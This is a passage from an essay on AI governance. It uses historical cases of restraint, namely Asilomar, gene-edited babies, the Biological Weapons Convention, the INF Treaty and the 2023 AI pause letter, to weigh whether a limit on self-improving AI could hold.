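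Few people at the meeting knew that money was also at stake. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes how Berg learned beforehand that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had applied for a patent on the technique. He kept quiet because the news might have wrecked the conference. The patent eventually earned about $255 million. Berg doubts that the same approach would work on today's controversies, which he says often involve economic self-interest.

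The rules that replaced the pause put some careful researchers at a disadvantage. In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, a Harvard team had to fly to a British military laboratory for strict enough containment. The start-up Genentech, which as a private company did not have to follow the NIH rules, used synthetic DNA and succeeded first, in 1978. Critics of restraint would predict this outcome, although Genentech was less restricted, not reckless. The pause itself delayed a few lines of research by months, and nobody intended it to end them permanently.

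### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use it to start a pregnancy until scientists had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to its use. The biophysicist He Jiankui used it anyway. In November 2018, he announced the birth of twin girls in China whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

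The norm lasted three years before somebody broke it. But other scientists condemned the experiment and did not rush to repeat it, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. The three children still appear to be the only publicly known cases.

Entrepreneurs have started to test the norm again. In 2025, three start-ups were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, have since closed, which the Center for Genetics and Society attributes to money problems and internal conflict. A reporter told KQED that the third, Preventive, has looked at moving its research to a country that allows it, possibly the United Arab Emirates.

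Professional bodies are trying to keep heritable human genome editing on hold. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeats a call by three gene-therapy organisations for a ten-year moratorium. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also want to wait at least ten years, partly because they see little medical need for editing embryos.

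That lack of need has probably protected the norm as much as any law has. Three-person IVF, which uses genetic material from a second woman to avoid certain inherited diseases, has attracted more customers. The United States prohibits it, but clinics in countries that don't regulate it now routinely sell it to foreign patients, according to an investigation that the Center for Genetics and Society summarised in November 2026. If embryo editing became safe and popular, clinics might well sell that abroad too. The moratorium has delayed embryo editing but would not prevent it permanently.

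### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. About 190 countries have joined, but the convention has no formal verification system. NTI, a security think tank, explains that such a system would be hard to design because any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry could make biological weapons.

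The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it for some 20 years. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders decided, at about the time Nixon stopped the American programme, to build a much larger one based on genetic engineering, which became the biggest in the world. Because the work was about to become illegal, they classified it more highly than their nuclear weapons. Outsiders learned about it mainly from scientists who defected or talked later, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

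Soviet motives were more complicated than those of a holdout exploiting a careful rival. By the late 1960s, the existing weapons programme was so unproductive that military commanders reportedly considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, wanted the state to invest in modern genetics. He reportedly said that nobody in the Communist Party would fund ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists largely agreed that it was Ovchinnikov who won political backing for the programme.

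Soviet advocates of the programme could also argue that the Americans were cheating. The United States had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Some Soviet officials may therefore have thought they were keeping up with a holdout that didn't exist. Inspections in both countries could have corrected that mistake and exposed the Soviet programme.

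The Soviet Union gained little from cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention, because it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme, and the treaty survived and still restrains most countries. A holdout that secretly built self-improving AI might gain much more.

Governments have found it very hard to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention after signing it. According to CBW Events, talks on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* shows that member states were still negotiating over compliance and verification in August 2026, before a review conference in 2027. This record is discouraging for proposals to sign an AI treaty now and work out the inspections later.

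### A treaty with inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles. Verification was strict, with inspectors watching the destruction, visiting bases at short notice and keeping a permanent watch outside a missile factory in each country.

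The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014, the United States formally accused Russia of having tested a cruise missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, 31 years after it took effect. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

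The INF Treaty's verification system worked as intended while it lasted. But after American intelligence found what it considered clear evidence of cheating, five years of complaints failed to bring Russia back into compliance. An AI agreement would face the same problem if its members could detect a violation but had no good way to punish it. The treaty also shows why even a well-verified agreement may only delay a technology. Both countries still knew how to make the missiles, and either could leave with six months' notice.

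### The pause that never began

More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, eventually signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under the letter's proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments would impose one if the developers didn't act quickly.

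No leading developer paused, and no government required them to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but the company kept improving GPT-4 and did not say it was following the letter. A company between two large training runs could have complied for months without changing its plans.

The letter therefore caused no visible delay. But we can learn little from it about whether careless developers overtake careful ones, because no developer held back and lost ground as a result. Most signatories had no frontier model to stop training, whereas Berg and his colleagues could start by stopping their own experiments. The 2026 statements from inside the AI companies are closer to the 1974 request in this respect.

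### What varied

The five cases differ in how much a holdout could gain, how many people could become one, and how easily others would notice:

| Case | Gain from carrying on | Who could carry on | Whether others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific credit, and later large profits | Specialist laboratories in a dozen or so countries | Usually, since scientists publish their results |
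| Gene-edited babies | A small market so far | Many laboratories and fertility clinics | Perhaps not until somebody talked |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful for a nuclear power | Any country with a developed drug industry | Rarely, without a defector |
| INF missiles | Modest, since similar missiles on ships and aircraft stayed legal | The two members, and countries outside the treaty | Usually |
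| Large AI models in 2023 | Very large | A handful of companies | Partly, once a company released a model |

How much people stand to gain by continuing seems to matter most. Having few capable developers should make a pause easier to arrange, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to stop. Few developers could have trained a model more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, yet no pause began. Many more people could try to edit an embryo, but hardly anyone has.

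Cobb draws a similar lesson from the history of biotechnology. He thinks no technology is inevitable, but that people have to debate it before it is commercialised. Once large financial interests are involved, he writes, it is too late to do much, and he gives today's AI as an example. The debate over full RSI is in one sense still early, because full RSI does not exist yet, but companies already earn money from the coding agents that lead towards it.

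*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues, more hopefully, that countries that flout international norms rarely attract innovation, because inventors also need capital, educated colleagues and the rule of law. Such countries can much more easily copy a technology that already exists, so preventing an invention should be easier than stopping its spread. This argument fits embryo editing well, because a clinic that moves abroad to escape the law leaves much of its expertise behind. It fits AI less well, because the developers most likely to refuse restraint are in the United States and China, the two countries best able to innovate.

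### When one success is enough

A norm can recover from a first violation if the damage is limited. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiment affected three children and perhaps their descendants, but every other laboratory could still decide not to copy him. A developer that set off the Singularity might leave everyone else unable to make any decisions, including whether to restore the norm.

A record that counts as a success for embryo editing could therefore be a complete failure for AI. One breach is publicly known in the eleven years since the 2015 summit, a rate of about 9% a year. If a limit on self-improving AI carried the same constant yearly risk, the median wait for a Singularity would be less than eight years. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single event, and an AI holdout would need far more money and equipment than He Jiankui did. Still, a limit on self-improving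 AI would need a much better record than most scientific norms have.

People have made similar claims about other technologies and been wrong. Before Asilomar, the biologist Sydney Brenner warned that accidents with engineered organisms would be "self-replicating and could also be contagious", so a single careless laboratory might have harmed everyone. Robert Pollack, the biologist who telephoned Paul Berg in 1971, spoke of a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Three decades later, Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented hazard to public health. The first atomic bomb did not settle who would rule the world either, because the Soviet Union had its own four years later.

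These examples give good reason to doubt confident predictions that one success will decide everything. But biologists learned that their experiments were safe by doing them gradually, under containment, with organisms that did not try to escape. If AI improved itself very quickly, developers might not have the same chance to learn from small mistakes.

The comparison also weakens the objection to restraint. If the first self-improving AI would be no more decisive than the first atomic bomb, a careful developer would lose less by letting a rival build it first. A critic can't reasonably dismiss the danger as another false alarm while also insisting that a holdout who built it first would gain a permanent advantage.

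If a single success would be disastrous for everyone, including the person responsible, there is less reason to be the holdout. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, shows this with a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, at a cost of 1. If only one builds it, that player takes 10 from the other. So far this is a prisoner's dilemma, but Grace adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs both players 10. Her payoffs imply the following:

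| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | If the other player builds | If the other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

At 50%, the value Grace uses, the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, though she stresses that the numbers are made up. The game also assumes that both players know the true danger, so good evidence about it could partly replace a treaty. Grace compares this to how the whole world avoids eating sand without any agreement, because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it.

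### Forgotten restraint

Grace argues more broadly that slowing a technology down is common. She lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research among valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also points out that many countries refrain from cloning and genetically modifying people without an explicit agreement to do so, even though using these technologies might make them more competitive.

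She thinks economic pressure is weaker than believers in inevitability suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though penicillin was hugely valuable and nobody was trying to stop its development.

AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, has looked for more examples. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others (*Resisted Technological Temptations Project*). AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. That is a temptation on the scale of AI, but the benefits would be spread across the world instead of going to whoever paid for the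 work.

In most of Grace's examples, restraint delayed a technology but did not prevent it. The strep A ban ended, and countries such as China kept building nuclear reactors while others stopped.

Both sides have to guess how often restraint works from a biased sample of cases, because a technology that people successfully abandon leaves no products or companies as reminders. Suppose that 100 groups tried to restrain a technology and 60 succeeded. If people remember 30 of the 40 failures but only 10 of the 60 successes, they will think restraint fails three times out of four, when it actually fails two times out of five.

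Searching for successes, as AI Impacts did, helps correct this but creates a bias the other way. The resulting list doesn't show how often people tried to hold back and failed. It may also include technologies that nobody much wanted. Grace wonders whether countries gave up some biological and chemical weapons only because they weren't useful.

Some moratoria that seem to have worked may have been broken in secret. In 1985, a historian counting successful treaties might have included the Biological Weapons Convention, because outsiders didn't yet know the scale of the Soviet programme. Historians are likely to miss more breaches when the work is easy to hide, which is also when restraint is most likely to fail.
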